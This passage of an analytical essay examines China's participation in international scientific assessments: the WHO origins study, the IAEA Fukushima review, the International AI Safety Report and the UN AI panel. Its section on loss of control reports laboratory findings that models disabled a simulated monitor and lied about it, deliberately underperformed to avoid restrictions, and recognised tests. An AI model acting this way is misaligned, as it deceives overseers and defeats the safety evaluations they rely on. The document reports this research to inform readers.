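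Ben Embarek said in the documentary that a laboratory employee who caught the virus while collecting samples from bats would come under one of the likely hypotheses, because the virus would have passed directly from bat to human. SAGO later put infections during field research in the laboratory category. The same event could therefore be rated "possible to likely" or "extremely unlikely", depending on how it was classified.

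### The second phase and SAGO

In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in the area where the first known patients lived. China rejected the plan. Officials argued that more research was unnecessary because the first study had already found a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", according to ScandAsia's *Following interview with Danish researcher*. They were refusing an audit on the basis of a phrase that Chinese scientists had helped negotiate, in a study that did no audit. This is the clearest benefit China drew from its seats on the joint team.

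SAGO, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, had 27 members, only one of them from an institution in China, and its reports did not need the agreement of a Chinese half. It published initial findings in 2022 and its main assessment in June 2025, after 52 meetings.

China had by then still not provided three things that WHO had requested, according to WHO (2025):

- hundreds of genetic sequences of the virus from early patients
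- more detail about the animals sold at markets in Wuhan
- information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories

The SAGO report, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), adds that WHO had asked several times for staff health records. SAGO received no raw data from any source. It had also asked Germany and the United States for information, including the data behind government reports on the virus, but had not received everything it needed.

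SAGO concluded that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but could not tell when, where or how the virus first infected people. It found no scientific support for the hypothesis that the virus was deliberately engineered, which the joint team had left out. It declined to give a likelihood for a laboratory accident.

The joint team rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" after accepting the laboratories' own reports that nobody had been ill. SAGO gave no ranking because it wanted the records behind those reports, not because there was new evidence of an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a laboratory had an infected worker, and the laboratory reports that it had none. If a laboratory with an infection would give the same answer four times out of five, the report lowers the chance only to 44 per cent. If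 outside inspectors check the health records instead, and would miss a real infection only one time in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to 9 per cent.

China's refusal to open records is weak evidence of guilt, since governments often keep sensitive files closed for other reasons. It also makes it harder to support the explanation that would clear the laboratories. SAGO reports that genetic material from the market pointed to several wild species that could have carried the virus, but nobody outside China has seen a full investigation of the farms and traders that supplied the animals. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) quotes a critic who thought the SAGO report added "almost nothing" to what a few independent researchers had already found. That is harsh, but without the data SAGO could do little more than review published papers.

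Four of the 27 members did not put their names to the report. Yungui Yang of the Beijing Institute of Genomics, a Russian member, a Cambodian member and Carlos Morel all asked not to be listed as authors, and Morel resigned two weeks before publication. The report gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether any of them thought the science was wrong. Yang was in an awkward position whatever he believed, because his institute had given a presentation to SAGO and belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which also runs the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

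### Liu Senlin and the Fukushima review

Japan decided in April 2021 to discharge water that had built up at Fukushima since the 2011 accident. A filtering system called ALPS removes most radioactive elements but leaves tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that is very hard to separate from water. The operator, TEPCO, therefore dilutes the water with seawater before releasing it. After announcing its decision, Japan asked the IAEA to judge whether the plan met international safety standards.

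The IAEA created a task force of its own staff and outside experts from 11 countries, including China, South Korea and Russia. According to the IAEA's executive summary, the outside experts gave advice in their individual professional capacity. The conclusions were the agency's own and no expert could block them, whereas the Chinese half of the WHO team could block that team's joint findings.

The Chinese expert was Liu Senlin of the China Institute of Atomic Energy. According to Bela's *Nuclear experts named in Fukushima waste water report not fully consulted*, he had taken part in review missions to Japan since early 2022. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan was consistent with the standards and that the discharge would have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment".

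Two days later Liu criticised the report in the state press. Global Times' *Chinese expert of IAEA working group disappointed over hastily released IAEA report* (2023) gives the fullest account of his objections. He said that the agency's staff had given the experts very little time to read the draft, had used their comments only "for reference" and had not discussed the revisions with them. After two years, he said, the experts had agreed on some points and disagreed on others. He objected that the review relied mainly on information from Japan and did not consider alternatives to discharge or the long-term reliability of the filters. He added that a plan that met the standards now might not meet them in 30 years. He wanted the IAEA's own laboratories and independent third parties to take samples.

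Liu did not claim that the main finding was wrong, and he credited the review with raising the technical requirements on Japan. His complaints about procedure were at least partly right, since the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that the report was not the product of consensus. Grossi said he had heard that one or two experts might have had concerns, but that none had raised them with him, and he called the report "scientifically impeccable", according to Reuters.

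Liu was also right that the review's scope was narrow. Japan had chosen to discharge the water before it asked for the review, so the agency could judge whether discharge was acceptable but not whether it was the best option. Grossi said the report did not endorse the plan.

The Chinese government went further than Liu. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the IAEA’s Releasing of a Comprehensive Report* (2023), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused Japan of using the Pacific as a "sewer" to save money. It also claimed that the IAEA had failed to corroborate the accuracy of Japan's data. This was an exaggeration, because in May the agency had published a comparison of several laboratories' tests of the treated water and concluded that TEPCO could measure it accurately.

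The ministry issued this statement on 4 July, the day Grossi delivered the report in Tokyo and two days before Liu's interview appeared, so somebody had evidently told officials about the experts' disagreements before the public heard of them. Both the ministry and Liu called the report's release hasty. This does not prove that Liu spoke on instructions, since an expert who thinks an agency has ignored him has his own reasons to complain. But his seat gave Beijing early knowledge of the review's weak points and a qualified critic to describe them.

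### Whether a seat produces assent

China, Russia and South Korea each had an expert on the IAEA task force. South Korea's government said within days that it respected the review and that Japan's plan met global standards. China banned all Japanese seafood when the discharge began in August 2023, and Russia later followed (Fortune, 2025). Because all three governments had the same kind of access to the review, their relations with Tokyo are a more likely explanation for their different responses than access is. South Korea's president was trying to repair ties with Japan at the time.

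Chinese experts signed only one of the three assessments, the joint WHO report, on which they had half the votes and which their government commended. In each case the Chinese members' public position matched Beijing's. Chinese IPCC authors and co-chairs have had more freedom to depart from Beijing's position. Zhang Xiaoye was able to present a timetable in Lima that his own delegation then rejected, but less was at stake for China in the dates of a climate report than in possible blame for a pandemic. Foreign readers can infer less from whether a Chinese expert signs an assessment when the stakes are higher.

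### Chinese samples from Fukushima

On 20 September 2024, China and Japan announced in separate four-point texts that they had settled on wider monitoring of the Fukushima water releases. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and Japan Reach Agreement on Ocean Discharge of Fukushima Nuclear-Contaminated Water* (2024) describes a new international arrangement in which participating countries "can carry out independent sampling and monitoring". The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Shared Recognition between Japan and China* (2024) mentions only "additional measures" to existing monitoring and never uses the word "agreement". In both texts, the monitoring would take place under the IAEA, and China would begin to restore seafood imports after independent sampling.

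Grossi's statement for the IAEA supports the Japanese description, since he said the measures built on sampling the agency was already doing. China gained the right to have its own scientists collect samples and its own laboratories test them, which was close to what Liu had asked for in 2023.

Sampling began in October 2024. In February 2025, Chinese, South Korean and Swiss scientists collected seawater near the plant with Grossi, according to the IAEA. Chinese laboratories, including the Third Institute of Oceanography, have since tested samples, according to ANS's *IAEA’s Grossi joins seawater sampling at Fukushima Daiichi* (2026).

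It matters where in the process the scientists take their samples. The batch that TEPCO released in October and November 2026 contained about 1.4 trillion becquerels of tritium in 7,835 tonnes of water, or roughly 180,000 becquerels per litre. TEPCO's limit for the diluted water is 1,500, so it has to dilute such a batch about 120 times. A sample from the sea alone would not reveal what was in the tanks, and a sample from the tanks would not reveal whether TEPCO had diluted the water properly. Chinese experts have had access at both stages:

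- In June 2025 they took part in sampling treated water before dilution. The participating laboratories' results were consistent with the IAEA's 2023 conclusions, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Publication of the Report on the Analytical Results of the Additional Measures* (2026).
- In July 2026, on the tenth mission, they sampled diluted water just before its release, as recorded in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Additional Measures under the IAEA Framework* (2026).

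The laboratories also check one another's results. Ten of them, from six countries including China and from the IAEA, measured the same seawater and flounder from September 2025. Almost all the results agreed, but one Russian laboratory's tritium figure was an outlier, according to 日本時事新聞's *処理水放出後の海水と魚、6か国とIAEAの分析値がほぼ一致 ロシアの1機関はトリチウムで外れ値* (2026), a Japanese news report. Because the laboratories all measure the same material, one would stand out if it invented an alarming figure, as would a Japanese laboratory that reported a figure far too low.

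In June 2025 China's customs administration announced that international monitoring and China's own sampling had found "no abnormal results", according to CGTN's *China to conditionally resume imports of aquatic products* (2025). It allowed seafood imports from most of Japan to resume but kept the ban on ten prefectures, including Fukushima. A Chinese agency had now published a finding in line with the IAEA's, something Liu's membership had not achieved in two years. The foreign ministry insisted that China still opposed the discharge, so Beijing had changed its policy without retracting its earlier statements, as it had with CFC-11.

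The reopening lasted only a few months. On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could justify Japanese military action. Twelve days later China suspended the imports again. Zhao (2025) reported in China Daily that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said Japan had failed to provide promised technical documents and, in the same answer, attacked Takaichi's remarks. VOV World relayed a report that China had also cited a need to monitor the discharge. No Chinese official is on record citing a bad sample, and the timing makes the dispute over Taiwan the obvious cause.

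*Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) reported that the ban was still in force a year later. Chinese scientists nevertheless kept travelling to Fukushima throughout 2026. TEPCO finished its 25th release on 13 November, bringing the total to about 196,000 tonnes, with another 1.22 million tonnes still in tanks. Xinhua's *Japan's cumulative release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater tops 190,000 tonnes* (2026) described the release in much the same terms that Chinese officials had used in 2023 and did not mention what the Chinese laboratories had found.

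### Who can open the evidence

Independent sampling can establish whether a measurement is right, which panel members can't do when one government supplies the data. But the sampling didn't address Liu's broader objections, because it can't show whether Japan should have chosen another method or whether the filters will still work in 2050.

Outside testing of the kind done at Fukushima would have achieved less in Wuhan. The water at Fukushima is still there, so anyone who doubts a result can test the next batch. Wuhan's authorities closed and disinfected the Huanan market on 1 January 2020, and investigators can no longer swab the animals that were on sale the month before. Outside experts could still examine patient records, stored samples, genetic sequences and laboratory files, which might narrow the possibilities considerably without identifying the first infection.

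In both cases outsiders needed the consent of the government that held the evidence, unlike the scientists who measured China's CFC-11 emissions from stations in Korea and Japan. Japan had good reasons to consent, because it wanted China, previously the largest buyer of its seafood, to resume imports, and it expected the samples to support its case. WHO had no similar trade benefit to offer China and no power to inspect. The Chinese government also already had a published finding that a laboratory accident was extremely unlikely. Opening the files could have confirmed or overturned that finding, and the government had little to gain from the risk.

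## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of tasks. China has a nominee on the report's advisory panel, but no government can block the text. As in Wuhan, outsiders need permission to see much of the evidence, but here companies hold most of it.

### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

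The report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration there on the dangers of advanced AI (Xu, 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, China Daily). Governments at the summit also agreed to support a scientific report. As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, to lead it. The UK government said the report's guiding principles drew on best practice at the IPCC and similar bodies.

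The AI report appears much more often than an IPCC assessment. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim version by 75 experts, came out in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 experts, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026 with more than 100. Between the two editions, Bengio issued two short updates because, as he wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, AI was moving too quickly for a yearly publication. The October update covered new capabilities, and the November update (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards.

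Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Britain will continue to provide the secretariat until governments agree on a long-term international home.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems. It dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the new United Nations scientific panel on AI. The January 2025 edition also had a section on the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, but the 2026 table of contents lists no such section. A government that cares more about access to AI than about extreme risks may therefore find the newer edition less relevant.

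### Who decides the text

Bengio does, in the end. The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, its writers and its wording. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit can nominate one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If members disagree with the text, the procedure has three steps:

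1. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus.
2. If they fail, the chair decides.
3. Members who still disagree after seeing a near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

These rules covered only the interim report and the first full edition, but the 2026 arrangements are similar. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that the writing team, led by the chair, had full discretion over the content. Specialists review early drafts. Companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior advisers and the panel then review a combined draft, and the writers use their comments "where appropriate".

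Governments could influence the 2025 edition, although the British government's page on it claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Governments chose the panel's members, many of whom are officials. The July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes staff of the British science ministry, France's enterprise directorate and the US Commerce Department. These officials could comment on drafts and persuade the writers to change them, but they couldn't require changes.

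Xu quotes the 2026 edition as warning that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, "cannot be recalled once released" and that their safeguards are easier to remove. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so Beijing has an interest in how the report describes them. If the Chinese nominee objected to a sentence about these models, the nominee could send a comment, argue at a panel meeting and ask for a footnote, but the chair could keep the sentence as it is. At an IPCC approval session, a delegation could hold out until the plenary softened or deleted the sentence.

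Outside experts had a similar advisory role in the IAEA's Fukushima review, and one of them, Liu Senlin, took his objections to the state press. A dissatisfied member of the AI panel can at least ask for an objection to be printed in the report.

### The people from China

The Chinese government's nominee is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The rules let the chair, rather than governments, choose the writers and senior advisers. Beijing therefore has less say over which Chinese scientists write this report than it does at the IPCC, where China's weather service submits a list of candidates.

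| Edition | Government's nominee | Writers | Senior advisers | Chinese companies among the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Zeng Yi | Kwan Yee Ng (Concordia AI) | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (Tsinghua University) | None, as Bengio excluded all companies |
| January 2025 | Zeng Yi | Ng | Yao and Zhang | Zhipu AI |
| February 2026 | Zeng Yi, according to the July 2025 panel list | Ng | Yao and Zhang | None |

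Concordia AI is a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang was president of the internet company Baidu before he moved to Tsinghua. The table leaves out two people from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Leila Khalatbari helped write the first two editions, and Pascale Fung was a senior adviser before she joined Meta.

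The same four people have represented mainland institutions throughout. They made up about 4 per cent of the experts on the January 2025 edition, roughly China's share of IPCC authors for the next assessment. Ng was the only writer among the four, and in 2026 she was one of 33 writers. China's representation is small given that, by the report's figures, its companies produced about a quarter of the world's notable AI models in 2024.

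The contributor lists give each person's employer but not their nationality, so they can't be used to count Chinese citizens at foreign universities. Guessing from surnames would be unreliable. Where Chinese researchers work matters because a researcher in Beijing can brief a ministry in person, and may also have to worry about what its officials think. A Chinese citizen at a British university has less access to those officials and less reason to worry about their opinions.

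China's companies have been less involved than its academics. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, reviewed the January 2025 edition. A year later, the industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and two South Korean firms, but no Chinese companies. There is no public explanation, so it isn't clear whether Chinese companies declined or the secretariat didn't ask them.

### How the 2026 edition treats loss of control

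The 2026 edition defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues think this would require a system that can undermine human control, has a tendency to do so, and has been deployed where it has the opportunity. An AI agent that can rent computing power and run its own code has more opportunity than a customer service chatbot.

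Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests. In one, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models switched off a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. While OpenAI's o3 model was working on a set of unrealistic tasks, its reasoning mentioned that the tasks might be a test.

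A simpler experiment illustrates how a system can acquire a goal that nobody intended. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, "get the coin" and "go to this spot" had earned the same reward, so there was no way to tell them apart.

Bengio and his colleagues judged in early 2026 that current systems could not cause a loss of control. Agents failed at long tasks and could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks. However, the length of the tasks they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, so this part of the assessment is already dated. In an interview with Transformer published at the report's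 launch, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The 2026 edition cites both groups and traces their disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. It gives no probability of its own and describes the risk as uncertain in likelihood but potentially extreme in severity.

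This is a fair description of a divided field. It also gives delegates less to dispute than an IPCC summary does. The 2007 dispute in Brussels was over a confidence level that represented a number, whereas this passage gives no numerical probability of losing control of AI for a delegate to lower. The drawback is that governments can use the same passage to justify quite different policies. One could prepare now because the harm might be extreme, and another could wait because nobody knows how likely that harm is.

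The 2026 edition also used Chinese sources. According to Xu, it discusses voluntary safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies and version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a 2025 document that categorizes AI risks and suggests measures against them. It also describes how open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had narrowed the gap with the leading closed models, in some cases to less than a year. The coverage of Chinese policy probably makes the report look less like a purely Western document to Chinese readers.

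### No recorded Chinese objection

No Chinese objection to the report's wording is known. Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland is the only panel member in the interim report's appendix of differing views. He found the tone "excessively negative" and wanted later editions to cover human rights assessments and the effects of AI on education and democracy. The contents lists of the two full editions include no such appendix, though a member's disagreement could appear in a footnote.

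If Zeng had objected to something, the public probably would not know. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat must collect the panel's comments but need not publish them, whereas the IPCC puts drafts, comments and replies online. No reporters attend panel meetings. If the writers accept a comment, the published text shows only the new wording. If they reject it, readers learn of the disagreement only if the panel member asks to have it noted.

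China may also have had little reason to object. The report recommends no policies and sets no targets, and it carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A nominee's silence therefore doesn't commit Beijing to anything, and the lack of a protest is much weaker evidence of agreement than the Chinese delegation's consent to an IPCC summary.

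Public praise from China is just as hard to interpret. DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* quotes Yao calling the interim report "timely and authoritative", but he had advised on the report and was speaking as an academic.

### Effects in China

The UK government published the 2025 executive summary in Chinese, Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish. The Chinese translation made the report easier to read in China, but it reflects a British decision rather than Chinese demand. Xu's article in China Daily described the 2026 edition favourably and at some length, but it was an English-language account of a seminar in Washington, so its intended readers were probably foreigners.

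Some governments have gone further. The Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), for example, presents the second edition and names Australia's panel member. It is unclear whether Chinese ministries have used the report in speeches, standards or regulations, because officials could have drawn on it without mentioning it.

China signed the Bletchley declaration, which mentioned "issues of control" along with misuse and cyberattacks, before any edition of the report existed, so the report does not appear to have introduced Beijing to the idea of losing control of AI. China's framework 2.0 came out after the January 2025 edition, so the report may have influenced it. Similar lists of risks would not prove this, since officials in Beijing could have read the same research as Bengio's team. The only connection on record is that the 2026 edition cites the framework.

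A better test is whether Chinese documents contain details that must have come from the report. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government warned of growing risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, judged this to be the first central government policy document to single out that danger. The warning probably didn't come from the report, although the January 2025 edition had a section on biological and chemical attacks. The white paper refers to a workshop that China had recently hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and its sections on biological and nuclear weapons don't mention AI. Officials following the report would probably have included biological weapons too.

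A few days earlier, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, had published its own review of AI safety. CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term, and it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Its factual judgments are close to those in the International AI Safety Report. The main difference is that CAICT ranked the risks, which Bengio's team avoided doing, and placed loss of control below data leaks by chatbots.

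CAICT also said that foreign safety tests focus on extreme risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. If CAICT is right, Chinese and foreign testers use similar methods but often test for different things. They may therefore lack the shared tests of validity that Haas's theory requires, and may reject each other's results even when they worry about the same risk.

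### What four academics can show about a state

A sceptic would point out that very few people are involved. Zeng, Yao and Zhang are scientists who already took AI safety seriously, and Ng works for an organisation devoted to it. None of them runs a regulator or an AI company. Sending a professor to comment on a report requires almost nothing of a government. On this view, China is represented because four individuals were interested and the government saw no harm in being listed.

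Zeng's other work partly supports this view and partly supports the opposite one. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, an annual forum organised by China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The report warns that advanced AI could threaten "even human survival". It proposes shared early warnings and emergency procedures, including ways to halt dangerous experiments, with the UN at the centre. Its listed contributors include CAICT, Alibaba Cloud and the centre that manages China's internet addresses, so Zeng, a panel member, was discussing the same risks with people much closer to Chinese policy.

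Yet the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety. AI Safety in China concludes that experts, not yet senior leaders, were driving the discussion of extreme risks there. The admission is notable because Concordia AI would like its government to care about these risks. Zeng seems close enough to the state to be heard, but there is less evidence that its leaders want his advice.

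The best reply to the sceptic is that Tang Xiaoyan, Qin Dahe and a few colleagues drew attention to ozone depletion and climate change before the Chinese state had made any commitment to address them. Some Chinese scholars may now be doing something similar for AI. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited warnings from leading AI scientists when he proposed a law that would let the State Council suspend dangerous AI projects.

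But Tang and Qin are remembered because the government later acted, and scientists whose warnings led nowhere are easier to forget. Officials also had material reasons to act on ozone and climate. China's place in the AI report shows that Beijing wants to be present and well informed. Beijing would show commitment more clearly if a regulator required companies to run tests the report describes, or if the government accepted a finding that embarrassed a Chinese company.

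### Evidence that companies hold

Commitment would matter more if governments held the evidence. Ozone researchers could collect air on a Korean island, and climate scientists use measurements from thousands of weather stations. But a company that builds a powerful AI system can choose which test results to publish, and it often knows things about the system that nobody else does. An assessment can cover only what companies release or what outsiders learn by testing their products.

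Bengio's team kept companies out of the process for the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. In that report, Bengio acknowledged that companies were responsible for most recent advances and for some of the research his team had cited, and he asked them to send evidence for the next edition. Fourteen companies then reviewed that edition. This gave the writers better information, but some of it came from the firms whose products they were assessing.

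A company can also decide when evidence becomes available. Writing for the January 2025 edition finished on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then released early results for o3, which did far better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio had to add a note at the front telling readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the experts wrote their assessment of the risks. He also wrote that there was no public information about what o3 could do outside such tests.

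Access alone doesn't solve the problem, because AI systems can behave differently when they are being tested, unlike the seawater that Chinese scientists sample for tritium. If a model recognises a test and does worse on purpose, the company may believe that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which makes safety testing before release less reliable.

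China's preference for open-weight models makes some of this easier, because anyone can download such a model and test it without asking the company. CAICT did so with 15 coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. CAICT rated two of the models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. A state think tank published these unflattering results about some of China's best-known AI companies, although AI Safety in China does not mention any scores for individual models.

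Researchers abroad can repeat such tests, which makes open-weight models more like CFC-11 than like the laboratory files in Wuhan. But they can't learn from a downloaded model what data the company trained it on, what went wrong during training or what the company has built but not yet released. Often only the developers can use the most capable systems. A Chinese nominee on an advisory panel can contribute very little about those systems, even with Beijing's full support, unless Chinese companies volunteer the information or the government orders them to provide it.

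### American withdrawal and the next edition

The US Commerce Department supplied a panel member for the first full edition, and one of its lawyers was still on the panel in July 2025. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists no US nominee and gives the number of countries as 29. There had been 30 before the United States left. According to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a newsletter relaying an account in TIME, Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. It was unclear whether they disliked the contents or were avoiding international bodies in general.

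Bengio called the decision "largely symbolic", and he was right about its effect on the text, because the report doesn't need any government's signature. American researchers still helped to write it, and American companies reviewed it. China remained on the list of supporting countries, which makes it look more cooperative than the United States, but by the same reasoning its support is also mostly symbolic.

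Britain's role as host could become a bigger obstacle to China's participation. A Canadian university professor chairs the report, British civil servants run the secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright. The group that Zeng helped to lead wanted the UN at the centre of AI safety, and complained that only a few countries took part in cross-border testing of advanced models. A Chinese official who shares that view might trust the science but still prefer another body to assess it.

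There is no sign yet of a date for a third edition. Earlier editions came out shortly before international AI summits, and BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates of the next summit as 21 and 22 June 2027. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so he now has a second assessment to work on.

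## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The Chinese government wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026) reports that China's envoy Li Song repeated this position in Vienna in April 2026. The UN now has its own assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments appointed its 40 members, two of whom are Chinese, but have no say over what the members write.

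### What the General Assembly set up

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a group of advisers, which proposed the panel. Governments accepted the proposal in 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a declaration on digital policy, and negotiated the details in 2025. The General Assembly adopted them without a vote on 26 August as Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

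Under the resolution, the members review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They publish one summary report a year, plus short thematic briefs when they see a need. The report must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The panel may not cover military AI. The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a June draft, described only the Compact's commitments as non-military in its opening. By 17 July, the opening of the draft also limited the panel's own activities to non-military uses.

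Selection has four steps:

1. The Secretary-General publishes an open call for candidates and gives "due consideration" to those whom governments nominate.
2. Each candidate discloses any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their independence. Those who become members must keep doing so.
3. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, balancing expertise, region, gender and countries' levels of technological development. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible.
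4. The General Assembly appoints them for three years.

The nationality limit affects the two leading AI powers most. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a count of notable AI models from 2025, in which the United States produced 59, China 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States made more than half of these models and China about a third, but the limit leaves each with 5 per cent of the seats.

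Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government, much like the ozone treaty's technology experts. The conflict-of-interest rules require disclosure but don't exclude anyone who has an interest, and the resolution doesn't say that the disclosures must be public. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

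No government can approve, amend or block the panel's text. Governments can question the co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year, and they receive the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting that includes companies and researchers. They still have some power over the panel itself, because they appoint its members, provide much of its money through voluntary contributions, and can decide in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027 whether the panel continues.

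### The vote of February 2026

Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly appointed them eight days later by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The panel can't regulate and is not allowed to recommend policy, so her complaint about regulation applies more to the Dialogue. But a government that expects shared assessments to lead to shared rules has reason to object to the panel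 early.

China voted in favour. Its representative asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". China uses "capacity-building" to mean helping poorer countries acquire the skills and technology to use AI. It also wanted the panel's work to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (the bloc Oweke had represented), regretted that anyone had called a vote.

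Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close ties to Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank. The UN's account of the meeting contains no similar complaint about the Chinese members.

### Wang Jian and Song Haitao

Wang Jian, who founded the Chinese cloud computing company Alibaba Cloud, now directs ZJ Lab and is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Song Haitao is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute and works on connecting new technology with industry and policy, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Wang in particular has closer ties to Chinese industry than Zeng Yi, Beijing's nominee to the International AI Safety Report.

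Neither man has a known leadership post on the panel. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Seven working groups drafted the first report, and a volunteer in each kept the group on schedule, but the published member list shows no roles other than co-chair.

Wang's career shows why the conflict rules matter. Alibaba makes Qwen, a family of open-weight models, and the panel's first report credits Qwen and the Chinese company DeepSeek with giving open AI a "powerful impetus". Any competent history of open models would mention both, so the passage is not a sign of bias. But under the resolution, members who disclose an interest in a company may still help write about its products.

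The Fudan essay describes the two men's membership as reflecting China's active engagement in the UN's work on AI. Formally, they serve in a personal capacity and do not represent China, though readers in China and abroad may reasonably doubt that distinction.

### What China has asked for

Governments disagreed in 2025 about how independent the panel should be. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted a light link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and more say over nominations. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence, and the resolution was closer to their position. China negotiated as a partner of the developing-country bloc, but the bloc's position is weak evidence of what China itself wanted, because 134 countries had to agree on it.

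China accepted the result. In remarks a month after the resolution passed, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called it a significant step forward in global AI governance (Ma, 2025).

The Chinese delegation explained its wishes more fully on 19 June 2026, when the co-chairs briefed the Assembly. According to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the Chinese speaker warned against an "AI Iron curtain", asked for more sharing of knowledge and open-source technology, and hoped that the report's recommendations would be practical and actionable. About an hour earlier, Bengio had told the meeting that the report would make no recommendations, because making them would quickly politicise the panel.

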